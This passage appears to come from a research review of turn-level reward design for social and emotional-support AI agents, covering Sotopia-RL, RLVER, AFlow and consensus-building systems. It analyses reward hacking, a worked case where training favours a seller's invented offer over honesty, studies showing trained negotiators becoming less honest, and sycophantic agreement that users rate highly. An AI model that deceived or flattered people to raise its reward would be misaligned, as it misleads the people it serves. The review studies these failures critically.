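With GPT-4o as both partner and judge, the trained model scored 7.17 on the hard set and 8.31 on the full set. Its hard-set score was the highest in the main comparison, ahead of GPT-4o at 6.97 and DSI, the next-best training method, at 6.87. But on the full set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.42 and a training method called EPO scored 8.41, so the paper's statement that Sotopia-RL beats all baselines holds only for the hard scenarios. Yu and colleagues also set aside a method that scored 7.50 on the hard set, because it writes over 640 tokens of reasoning per turn.

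They then varied the reward, using the imitation-trained model as the partner:

| Training reward | Goal score, hard set |
|---|---|
| none (imitation only) | 6.76 |
| the final score for every turn | 5.61 |
| the final score for the single most important turn | 6.64 |
| the final score divided among the turns | 6.74 |
| credit × final score, goal only | 7.21 |
| credit × final score, relationship only | 7.24 |
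| credit × final score, goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 |

Turn-level rewards don't automatically help, since three of the schemes left the model no better than plain imitation. The score was higher when the judge read the whole conversation before assigning credit (7.81) than when it read only the conversation up to each turn (6.69).

A reward for relationships alone raised the goal score as much as a reward for goals did. Good relations may help people get what they want, or the judge may give higher goal scores to pleasant conversations. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The choice of dimensions and weights also matters more than the main text suggests. Adding believability lowered the score to 6.30, and doubling the weight on the goal lowered it to 7.05.

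Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who propose a competing method in *SAVOIR*, got a less favourable result when they reran Sotopia-RL with its official code. It scored 6.68 on the hard set with GPT-4o as partner. In one of Yu and colleagues' own robustness tests, it scored 7.39 in what appears to be the same setting. These differences are larger than Sotopia-RL's lead over its nearest rival, so the exact ranking is hard to trust.

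*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 259 other scenarios and averaged the results over four partner models. Sotopia-RL achieved 48.6 percent of its goals, compared with 42.3 percent for the untrained model and 47.4 percent for imitation alone. The relationship score, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.31 for the untrained model to 0.26 for Sotopia-RL, even though the Sotopia-RL reward includes relationships. On a second benchmark, with scenarios from film and television scripts, the relationship score rose from 0.36 to 0.39.

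### Tests for reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. A model might learn phrases that one judge scores highly, or exploit one easily persuaded partner. Yu and colleagues tested for this by changing the partner and the judge. Sotopia-RL scored higher than the imitation-trained model with all five partners, by 0.17 points (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 1.48 (GPT-4o), and with all five judges, by 0.86 to 1.49 points.

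This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of GPT-4o. The five judges could still share a weakness, most obviously a preference for length, and none of the tests controlled for length. Training increased the average turn from 37 words to 77 and the average conversation from 14.4 turns to 19.6, close to the limit of 20. Yu and colleagues present these figures as evidence that the model hasn't collapsed into short, repetitive replies. But human players in the original Sotopia study averaged 17 words per turn and achieved more of their goals than GPT-4, which averaged 46.

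Human raters offer a better check. Without knowing which method had produced which conversation, they scored 28 hard-set conversations per method:

| Method | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π (an earlier method) | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Credit for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Sotopia-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters also ranked Sotopia-RL first, but its lead over Sotopia-π was about half as large as in GPT-4o's ratings. Adding relationships and knowledge to the reward raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.60 points and the human raters' scores by 0.09, which is very little on 28 conversations. The evidence for rewarding several dimensions therefore comes mostly from the kind of judge that supplied the training rewards.

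*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this problem in a model trained on conversations to which GPT-4 had given high goal ratings. On the hard set, GPT-4 scored that model almost as high as an agent running on GPT-4 (5.71 against 5.89), but human raters saw a larger gap (4.29 against 5.25). GPT-4's overestimate was more than twice as large for the model trained on its ratings. *One Model, All Roles*, which trains models by having them play every part in a conversation, also reports reward hacking as a practical difficulty.

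### Agreement about credit

Sotopia-RL relies on a judge model, GPT-4o, to label how much each turn mattered. To test whether the labels depended on the choice of judge, Yu and colleagues had other language models label the same turns. The labels correlated at above 0.7, so the models ranked the turns similarly, and a developer could probably use a cheaper judge.

Correlation between judges is weak evidence that the credit is right. If one judge gives three turns credits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 and another gives them 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the correlation is perfect, although they disagree about every turn. Judges will also agree on easy cases, such as giving little credit for "goodbye". And models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. If they all overrate the turn just before the negotiators reach a deal, their scores will match on that turn even though they are wrong.

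A more informative check compares GPT-4o's labels with people's. Four annotators labelled the turns of 20 conversations, and their labels correlated with each other at between 0.72 and 0.93. GPT-4o's labels correlated with theirs at between 0.64 and 0.77. Its labels evidently match people's to a large extent, though less closely than people's match each other. Yu and colleagues consider this kind of check optional as long as the trained model performs better. That would be reasonable if people had measured all of the improvement, but most of the evidence for it comes from measurements by other models.

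A turn's credit also can't be checked against an observed fact, because nobody knows how the chair negotiation would have gone without the second turn. Feng and colleagues try to estimate this by simulation. They remove some of the agent's turns, along with the partner's replies to them, simulate two continuations from what remains and average the final scores. They repeat this for many subsets of turns. A turn's credit is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of the average amount the turn adds to the expected score over all the orders in which the turns could be put back.

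In the paper's example, one of three turns adds 1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 points in the six possible orders, so its credit is the average, 5.4/6 = 0.9. Before rescaling, the credits of all the turns add up to the full conversation's expected score minus that of an empty one. This is a more principled way to divide credit than relying on a judge's impression, but two continuations are a very small sample, and a conversation with missing turns may not make sense.

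Feng and colleagues report a score of 7.18 on the hard set, compared with 6.68 in their rerun of Sotopia-RL. Five expert annotators judged Feng and colleagues' credits fairer in 67.1 percent of comparisons and Sotopia-RL's fairer in 15.7 percent.

SocialRL scores each turn without hindsight. After each turn, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six dimensions, such as progress towards the goal and attention to the relationship, and scores the turn by the share of criteria it meets. These scores correlated at 0.82 with human ratings of 497 turns. The last turn also receives a reward based on the final outcome, and a separate model learns to predict future rewards so that earlier turns can receive some of the credit. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes similar turn-by-turn judging for agents that use software tools.

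### When a misleading claim wins

Yu and colleagues mention the misleading claim to explain why each turn needs its own score, but their method can reward it. They instruct the judge to consider how critical a turn was, "not the quality of the utterance itself". In the chair example, the invented offer of $95 earns the highest reward of the three turns because it changed the buyer's mind, and a genuine offer with the same effect would earn the same reward.

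Training favours the seller's false claim only if it works and does better than the alternatives, since training compares different versions of the same turn. If the buyer had walked away and the seller's goal score had been 2, the second turn would have earned at most (0.2 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.23, assuming the same relationship and knowledge rewards. Now suppose the seller could have said truthfully, "I restored it myself last year", and that this usually leads to a goal score of 6 and a slightly warmer relationship. With full credit for the goal and a relationship reward of 1, the honest turn earns (0.6 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.40. The lie earns 0.47, so training favours it.

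The relationship dimension would reverse this only if the lie's relationship reward fell below −2. That could happen if the buyer found out or the judge disapproved strongly. But the conversation usually ends before the buyer could find out, and a deceived buyer has no reason to be less friendly. The role-play may not establish whether another buyer exists, so the judge can't necessarily tell that the claim is false. The knowledge dimension wouldn't penalize the lie, because it measures what the seller learned, not what the buyer came to believe.

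Lying would most naturally be penalised under social rules, but Sotopia-RL leaves that dimension out of the reward. If it were added as a fourth dimension with equal weight, the honest turn would score higher only if the judge deducted more than 2 points for the lie. Deductions that large are rare. The trained model's average score for social rules was −0.06 on the hard set and −0.08 on the full set, so at most 4 percent of its full-set scores can have been −2 or lower. GPT-4 also judged this dimension leniently in the original study.

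None of this proves that Sotopia-RL made the model less honest. The model's average score for social rules hardly changed during training, and its accuracy on a test of common-sense moral questions stayed the same. However, the paper contains no direct measurement of honesty, and it lists deceptive behaviour among the risks that current tests may miss. The score for keeping secrets, another dimension that the reward left out, fell from −0.09 to −0.61 on the full set.

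In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) provide more direct evidence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to haggle over groceries, rewarding it only for its share of the available gain, with zero for no deal. A judge model, given both sides' true price limits, rated honesty from 0 to 4. Honesty fell by about 0.35 points in models trained as buyers and by up to 0.72 in models trained as sellers. With one training algorithm, the seller's average price was higher than the most the buyer should have been willing to pay. These results show that rewarding success can reduce honesty even when individual turns aren't scored.

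In the same study's tests of five models without special training, the player who knew both price limits usually made misleading claims and still got the worse deal. After training, buyers depended on their messages, and their price advantage almost vanished when the researchers switched the messages off. Trained sellers relied more on aggressive offers.

Honesty can also earn a high reward when it is effective. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a furniture seller admits that a dresser's handle has come off but says it is included. Their reward model rates this turn highly, whereas they say baseline models often treat any mention of a defect as a negative. But the reward model's training scores also come from simulated outcomes, so hiding the defect would earn just as much if it worked equally well and nobody noticed.

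## Scoring advice and emotional support by the listener's reaction

A judge can assess a negotiation by comparing the deal with what each side wanted. But someone who tells a chatbot about a bad week may only want to feel better, in which case their reaction is itself the result. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to train a small language model. The model talked to simulated users about their problems, and its reward was a number representing how the user felt at the end.

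### Simulated users with hidden needs

The simulated users come from the Sentient evaluation, which *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced to test the social skills of language models. A language model, usually DeepSeek-V3, plays each user. It receives a character profile, a detailed account of what has happened to the character, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. The eight possible intentions include wanting practical advice, wanting somebody to listen, and wanting the other person to agree that the character is not at fault. The user may hint at the intention but must not reveal it, so the model being tested has to work it out.

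After each reply, the simulator answers five questions:

1. What is the reply trying to express?
2. Does it fit the user's goal and hidden intention?
3. What would this character think about it?
4. How would the character feel about it?
5. By how much, from −10 to +10, should the emotion score change?

The simulator then writes the user's next message to match the new score. The character's background also includes prewritten rules about which kinds of reply raise or lower the score, so the score depends heavily on whether the model's replies fit the hidden intention.

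*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same evaluation, sets out the remaining rules. Every conversation starts with a score of 40, succeeds if the score reaches 100 and fails if it drops below 9. Six perfect replies are enough to succeed. With a limit of ten replies, the model must gain an average of at least 6 points per reply to reach 100.

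In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user has been going to many events but feels that something is missing. GPT-4o suggested that the user might be looking for a deeper connection, and the score rose from 40 to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base and listed possible causes, and the score fell to 30.

### Final score or change at each turn

There are several ways to turn such scores into rewards. Suppose the person who missed a promotion secretly wants to hear that it was not their fault, and the conversation ends after four replies:

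| Reply | Score after the reply | Reward from final score | Reward from current score | Reward from change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That must hurt after all the work you put in." | 48 | 0.61 | 0.48 | +0.08 |
| "Have you asked your manager why?" | 42 | 0.61 | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| "It sounds as if nobody noticed what you did." | 51 | 0.61 | 0.51 | +0.09 |
| "Your manager clearly overlooked you." | 61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | +0.10 |

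In RLVER's experiments, Wang and colleagues divide the final score by 100 and use the result as the reward for the whole conversation. This is an outcome reward, even though the simulator produces a score at every turn. When describing the method, they also mention a reward for each turn, equal to the current score. That would be an odd way to measure a single reply, because the second reply above would earn 0.42 even though it made the user feel worse.

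Only the last column measures the effect of each reply. As in mathematics, the changes add up to the final score minus the starting score (0.61 − 0.40 = 0.21).

Several later methods do reward the change. During training, *EIBench* (2026) rewards a reply that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, regardless of what happens later. *MICA* (2026) also judges each reply by the emotional shift it causes. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) simulates several more turns and measures how much the user improves over them. It also gives more weight to comfort or to guidance, depending on which the user currently prefers.

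A reply that suits the start of a conversation may not suit the end, so *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes new scoring criteria for each turn. Adding these criteria to RLVER and MICA improved results on three benchmarks. The paper warns that such a reward can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

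### RLVER's results and failures

Wang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with no special training in emotional support. They wrote 500 scenarios for training and 100 for testing. They compared two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They also compared requiring the model to write out its reasoning before each reply with having it reply directly.

| Model | Average final score | Conversations that succeeded | Conversations that failed |
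|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO, direct reply | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO, reasoning first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO, direct reply | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO, reasoning first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% |

The best version nearly matched GPT-4o, a much larger model. It kept most of its other abilities, and its score on a mathematics test fell only from 77.8 to 76.6. The gain was smaller in everyday chat, which the training did not cover. Its score there rose from 37.8 to 62.1, while GPT-4o scored 80.9.

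However, the test uses the same simulator and the same eight hidden intentions as the training, so a model that has learned which replies DeepSeek-V3 scores highly will do well on it. Wang and colleagues call their rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change through written reasoning. A reader can follow that reasoning but has no real feeling to check it against.

Zhang and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the scores are realistic. First, four annotators read 100 excerpts and said whether the user's score should go up or down. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85.3 percent of the time and with each other 78.5 percent of the time. Neither figure is corrected for chance, and the annotators were guessing how a fictional character would feel. Second, the scores had a correlation of 0.82 with a questionnaire that counselling researchers use to assess relationships.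 But DeepSeek-V3 filled in the questionnaire, using thoughts it had written for the characters.

RLVER also had some clear failures. Models that replied directly tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you", and the PPO version suffered what Wang and colleagues call a "catastrophic collapse" during training. All the trained models shifted from solving problems towards expressing empathy. Another language model rated them on a scale from −5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy), and the best version ended at +4.08. It still rarely gave advice, but the advice it gave went from lowering the user's score to raising it.

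A stricter simulated user made the training less effective. This version hid its needs better and responded well to 33.1 percent of supportive replies, compared with 52.4 percent for the ordinary version. Training with the stricter user produced a score of 66.4 with reasoning and 19.8 without. Models trained with the ordinary users did better even when tested with the stricter ones, scoring 59.6 against 44.7 with reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict user gives a weak model too little positive feedback to learn from.

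### Scoring the reply itself: AFlow

A developer can also have a judge score the reply instead of the user's feelings. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, do this in a system called AFlow. One language model plays the person seeking help, another writes the replies, and a third rates each reply from 0 to 5 on empathy (E), information quality (I), human-like naturalness (H) and strategic efficacy (S). The reward is

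r = (0.1E + 0.1I + 0.1H + 0.2S) / 2.5.

If "Have you asked your manager why?" receives 2 for empathy, 4 for information, 4 for naturalness and 3 for strategy, its reward is 1.6/2.5 = 0.64. This is fairly high, even though the reply made the simulated user above feel worse.

AFlow uses these rewards to compare strategies, such as asking a question or offering reassurance. It tries a strategy, simulates up to three further turns and averages their rewards to get the strategy's value. If those turns earn 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, its value is 0.8. The average leaves out the reward for the reply that carried out the strategy, so an awkward question can still get a high value if the conversation goes better afterwards.

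Repeating this for many alternatives gives a tree of possible conversations. Training then treats value as a flow that divides among the branches:

flow at a later point = flow at an earlier point × probability of the strategies chosen in between.

For example, if a point has a flow of 0.8 and the model asks a question there with probability 0.75, the point after the question should have a flow of 0.6. Training penalises departures from this rule over short and long stretches of conversation, which ties early choices to later results.

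Zou and colleagues tested AFlow on two collections of support conversations, ESConv and ExTES. AFlow chose the same strategy as the original supporter 65.1 percent of the time on ESConv and 64.5 percent on ExTES, compared with 61.2 and 60.5 percent for Claude 3.5 and 58.4 and 57.8 percent for GPT-4o. Its wording was also closer to the original replies on most measures. These tests measure resemblance to existing conversations, so a reply could match perfectly without helping the person, or help a great deal with a strategy the original supporter did not use.

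### How much depends on the simulated user

Both systems learn from simulated people, and the choice of simulator strongly affects the scores. When Zhang and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o as the simulated user, the average score of the models they tested rose from 46.5 to 64.8. GPT-4o rewarded superficial reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 marked it down. The ranking of the models changed little, so the choice of simulator may not matter much for a leaderboard. It matters more for training, because a model trained with GPT-4o as its user could learn to offer empty reassurance.

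Changing the model that plays the user can also change the rankings. Xu and colleagues compared four ways of guiding the same model through a conversation, including their own method, which keeps track of what the user might need. When Claude Opus 4.6 played the user instead of DeepSeek-V3, their method stayed first, but the second-best method fell from 70.2 to 49.0 and came last. The user's personality also made a large difference. Given a plain prompt, one model scored 74.2 with emotionally guarded users and 40.8 with hostile ones.

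Xu and colleagues also asked people which conversations were more supportive. With one model, their method scored 13.8 points higher than the plain prompt on the Sentient evaluation, but human annotators preferred it in only 45 percent of 40 pairs. With another model, it scored 19.5 points higher, and people preferred it in 58 percent. These samples are small, and people preferred the method more clearly on ESConv. Still, a large lead with a simulated user evidently does not guarantee that people will see much difference.

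In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected that simulated users are too cooperative. They asked eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients, based on cases from their own practice, in conversations with Chinese support systems. The counsellors gave minimal answers, rejected suggestions and avoided the main issue. The paper reports that the systems often gave advice before exploring the problem and took the client's side too readily.

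The researchers then built a simulated user that behaves in these ways and tested 17 systems with it. For comparison, they ran the same 50 personal situations with an ordinary simulated user. A judge model rated the conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4, the best system overall, scored 1.52 for improving the difficult user's mood. This was 68.9 percent lower than its score with the ordinary user, which implies that the ordinary-user score was about 4.9. Its consistency score fell by only 13.6 percent.

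Part of the fall in mood comes from the simulator itself, which has a 30 percent chance at each turn of making the user's emotional state worse, whatever the reply. The chance that this never happens in ten turns is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. This may be realistic, since real people have bad moments that nobody caused. But a reward based on the change at each turn would penalize whichever reply came just before the decline.

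Unlike Wang and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that difficult users were useful for training. They had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 conversations with ordinary users and 1,000 with difficult ones, then trained a small model to imitate them. With difficult users, the untrained model scored 1.28 for adapting its strategy. Training on ordinary conversations raised this to 2.14, training on difficult ones to 2.50 and training on a mixture to 2.62. The results may differ from RLVER's because Yang and colleagues' model had good replies to copy, whereas RLVER's model had to discover them by trial and error with a user who seldom rewarded it. Mood improvement remained poor, at 1.42 for the model trained on the mixture.

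### Users prefer agreement

Even a perfect simulation of people's reactions would raise a further problem, because people tend to like advice that agrees with them. Excessive agreement or flattery by an AI model is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the user was in the wrong in all 2,000 cases, but the models said, on average, that the user was not at fault in 51 percent of them.

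Two experiments then measured the effects. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in such a conflict and read either a sycophantic reply or one that matched the community's verdict. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. All ratings used a seven-point scale.

The sycophantic replies made participants more convinced they were in the right, by 2.04 points in the first experiment and 1.04 in the second. Participants also became less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 0.49 points. Yet in both experiments they rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A reward based on these reactions would have favoured the sycophantic replies.

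The experiments measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so they do not show whether anyone apologised later. In the second experiment, nobody could check who had been at fault. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, which may partly explain the effect.

Feedback from everyday use is more mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions than to conversations in general. The share was well below average when the AI had actually distorted the user's value judgements or actions, but above average when it had distorted their beliefs about reality. People's reactions may therefore reveal some kinds of harm, but they are a poor guide when people have come to believe something false.

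Some of RLVER's training scenarios directly reward sycophancy. In 66 of the 500, the user's hidden intention is to hear that they are not at fault, so agreeing raises the score whatever the facts are. In another 132, the user wants critical analysis or help with self-reflection, which should reward more challenging replies. But in both cases the model is rewarded for giving users what they already want, and nobody plays the manager, friend or relative on the other side of the story.

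### Outcomes weeks later

A good reaction to advice would be better evidence of progress if it predicted how people were doing some weeks later. People do act on AI advice, though not blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalised models, cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification.

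People can follow advice without benefiting from it. To find out whether advice helps, researchers need to randomly assign people to receive different kinds of advice or none. Comparing people who followed the advice with people who ignored it is not enough, because those with more money, energy or support may find advice easier to follow and may also recover sooner without it.

Randomised trials over longer periods are feasible. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of the app Flourish among US college students. The app's chatbot holds short supportive conversations and recommends coping strategies. The trial was designed to distinguish improving students' well-being from preventing its decline. Because the conversations lead into well-being activities, a trial of the whole app cannot isolate the effect of the chatbot's advice.

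*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes closer to testing a reward. Its researchers varied how strongly a model tried to build a relationship with the user, for example through humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, and studied people over repeated conversations. They distinguish liking an AI from wanting to return to it, and warn that features that appeal at first may later fail to support well-being or even undermine it.

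A similar trial could test RLVER's central assumption. One group would talk to a model trained on users' moods and another to a model trained on some other measure of good advice. Several weeks later, researchers would ask both groups how the problem they had discussed turned out. RLVER's experiments stop when the simulated conversation ends.

### Feeling heard and being well advised

People are the authority on whether they feel heard, so an expert can't overrule someone who says a reply felt cold. Their reactions can also reveal real faults in a reply, such as the hasty advice that Yang and colleagues' counsellors complained about.

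Only real people have that authority, though, and a simulated user's score is only a language model's estimate of what they would feel. Their authority is also limited to their feelings. The person who missed the promotion knows whether the question about the manager hurt, but not whether the manager had a good reason.

Good advice can also be unwelcome. In the example above, asking about the manager lowers the person's mood by 6 points and blaming the manager raises it by 10, so a reward for each change in mood would teach the model to blame the manager. The person would then never hear what the manager could have explained, for example that the job requires a certificate they could get by spring.

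One possible answer is to judge replies over a longer stretch of conversation. An unwelcome question doesn't lower RLVER's final score if the simulated user's mood recovers before the end, and a method that looks several turns ahead can also allow for that recovery. But the benefit of the certificate comes months after any of these simulated conversations has ended. Developers can also include more simulated users who want to be challenged, as RLVER partly does. This would make the model franker, but mainly with people who appear to want frankness.

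It seems better to score whether a reply made the person feel heard separately from whether its advice is sound. The person's reaction can show the first, while someone else judges the second, perhaps using criteria written by experts. Yang and colleagues include a measure of the second kind, based on whether a reply acknowledges the person's feelings without agreeing blindly. Developers would still have to decide how much discomfort good advice justifies. They cannot ignore the person's reaction entirely, because people stop listening. In the Sentient evaluation, four very badly received replies take the score from 40 to 0 and end the conversation, so the user would never see sound advice saved for the fifth.

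## What counts as progress in a disagreement

Only the person asking for advice needs to find the reply helpful, but a disagreement has at least two sides, and a remark that satisfies one may annoy the other. A developer who wants to reward good turns therefore has to decide what the conversation should achieve. A turn could count as progress if it changes one side's mind, brings the group closer to agreement, or improves the exchange itself, whoever prevails, and researchers have tried to measure all three.

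### Changing someone's mind

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for the turn at which a listener is persuaded. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A small Llama model processes the conversation, and after each turn the probe estimates the probability that the persuader has succeeded. They trained the probe on about 100 successful and 100 unsuccessful conversations, all written by GPT-4o.

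Language models also supplied the turn labels. In DailyPersuasion, a set of synthetic dialogues, GPT-4o labelled each of the listener's turns as persuaded, not persuaded or uncertain. The researchers reviewed these labels by hand and report a kappa above 0.95. The probe matched 91 percent of the labels, but this figure excludes the uncertain turns. In the paper's one fully labelled example, a keen gamer is gradually persuaded to volunteer at a food bank, and three of the gamer's six turns are labelled uncertain. A step-level reward would depend heavily on turns like these, because the listener's mind is changing in them.

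The team also used PersuasionForGood, a set of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. GPT-4.1 identified the turn where persuasion happened in 100 of these conversations, and the paper's first author checked 26 of its choices and disagreed with 4. People usually made up their minds around the middle of the conversation. In the synthetic dialogues, they decided in the last turn or two, so a reward model trained on synthetic data might identify the wrong turn in real conversations.

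When a listener refused to donate, the probe's estimated probability of success fell sharply, as it should, but then wrongly rose again while the two people exchanged polite goodbyes. This error would matter a great deal in training, because if the reward for each turn were the change in probability, the goodbyes would be rewarded.

A donation doesn't prove that the donor changed their mind. In the paper's example of a success, the listener offers to help "as much as possible" before the persuader has named the charity. Detecting a change of mind requires knowing what the person thought beforehand.

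Other researchers already use turn-by-turn success as a training signal. In *DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025), a judge model scores every turn of a simulated conversation, and a small network learns which move to make next. The tasks include persuading someone to donate. The main measures are the success rate and the number of turns needed, so a listener's careful questions count only as a delay.

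Both sides in a real dispute are trying to persuade, so a reward for persuasion has to favour one of them. It also gives full credit to a side that wins with a misleading claim.

### Reaching agreement: the Habermas Machine

Rewarding agreement avoids deciding in advance which side should win. The best-known attempt to do this is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

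About five participants each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts many group statements. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a simulated election uses the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show. The participants vote on these statements and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for a second vote.

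Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a bonus for winning. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The team measured division by subtracting the smaller camp's share of the group from the larger camp's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points after deliberation, roughly as if one person had joined the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous views rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so the mediation evidently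 contributed to the increase.

The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, but its opinions had a weight of 36 percent in the revised statements. Even so, the majority camp grew in 29 to 32 percent of discussions and the minority camp in only 20 to 26 percent. The agreement score doesn't distinguish between people who joined the majority because they were convinced and those who were merely tired of arguing. Tessler and colleagues also point out that the system does not check facts, so a group can agree on something false.

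*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to be organised around reaching consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that the reward model may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, in which case the simulated election would misrepresent their votes. Taking part also requires time, since people still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) addresses this by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

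### Agreement among simulated stakeholders

In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) leave people out. Their method began as a prompt for moral dilemmas. The model tells the situation as a story, naming a protagonist, listing everyone with a stake, following the consequences at least two steps ahead, stating what is uncertain and then committing to a decision.

On 100 everyday dilemmas, between 15 and 31 percent of ordinary step-by-step answers named at most one affected party, depending on the model. With the new prompt, the figure was about 1 percent or less. Some of this drop comes simply from the prompt asking for a list of stakeholders. A long conventional prompt that asked for every relevant perspective also reduced the figure to 3 percent or less.

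The researchers then extended the method to a debate among three agents: the person who must decide, the person most affected and a third party. It has five rounds:

- Round 0: each agent writes its own account of the dilemma.
- Round 1: the agents rebut one another.
- Round 2: each agent states a final position.
- Round 3: a moderator, also a language model, writes a compromise. Each agent accepts it, accepts it with modifications or rejects it.
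- Round 4: the moderator writes a new proposal that addresses the requested modifications. Each agent must accept or reject it.

Cooper and Velásquez compared this protocol with three simpler designs on a calibration set of five dilemmas built to produce conflict:

| Design | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Agents debate and choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents may also propose new actions | 9% |
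| Agents respond to the moderator's compromise (Round 3) | 0% |
| Agents vote yes or no on the revised proposal (Round 4) | 95% |

The agents' arguments did not produce the rise from 6 to 95 percent. When the agents could propose new actions, a workable compromise emerged in 82 percent of debates, but they did not settle on it on their own. When the moderator presented the compromise, no agent rejected it, but each wanted a different modification. In round 4, the proposal was revised to cover an average of 2.98 of the 3 requests, and at the same time the agents lost the option of asking for more.

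The study does not separate the effects of these changes. Since nobody had rejected the earlier compromise, a yes-or-no vote on it might also have produced near-unanimity. The 95 percent figure covers only the 82 of 100 debates that reached the final vote. Of those 82, 78 ended in full consensus, so the rate is 78 percent if the 18 debates that didn't reach the final vote count as failures.

Four of the 246 individual votes were rejections, all in debates where GPT-5.4 nano played the parties. They came from roles whose interests the proposal harmed, such as a future pedestrian in a dilemma about self-driving cars. When GPT-4o played the parties in the same five dilemmas, all 42 debates that reached a vote ended unanimously. Cooper and Velásquez interpret the rejections as positions that no compromise can accommodate, but whether a role rejects a proposal seems to depend partly on which model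 plays it.

This is one reason the agents' agreement doesn't show that a proposal is fair. A single model plays all three parties in a debate, and none of them has to live with the result. The protocol also represents only three parties. In the paper's opening example, a city considers closing two blocks to cars, which would affect shopkeepers, residents, delivery drivers, disabled visitors and emergency crews. A plan could win all three votes by shifting its burdens onto a group that isn't represented.

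Even real people sometimes accept an unfair deal because refusing would leave them worse off. According to the paper itself, "procedural multi-stakeholder convergence is not stakeholder consent". A first check would be to show the proposals to people who hold these roles, including some the protocol left out.

### Improving the exchange

Political scientists have a way to score a debate without asking who won it. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, basing it on Habermas's account of good discussion. A coder divides the debate into speeches and looks for demands, meaning proposals about what should or should not be done. Each speech that contains a demand then receives codes in seven categories:

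| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0 = an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1 = normal |
| Level of justification | 0 = no reason; 1 = a reason without a clear link to the demand; 2 = one complete justification; 3 = two or more |
| Content of justification | 0 = group interests; 1 = neutral; 2 = the common good |
| Respect for the groups affected | 0 = only negative remarks; 1 = nothing explicit; 2 = at least one positive remark |
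| Respect for others' demands | the same three codes |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0 = ignored; 1 = mentioned but disparaged; 2 = treated neutrally; 3 = valued |
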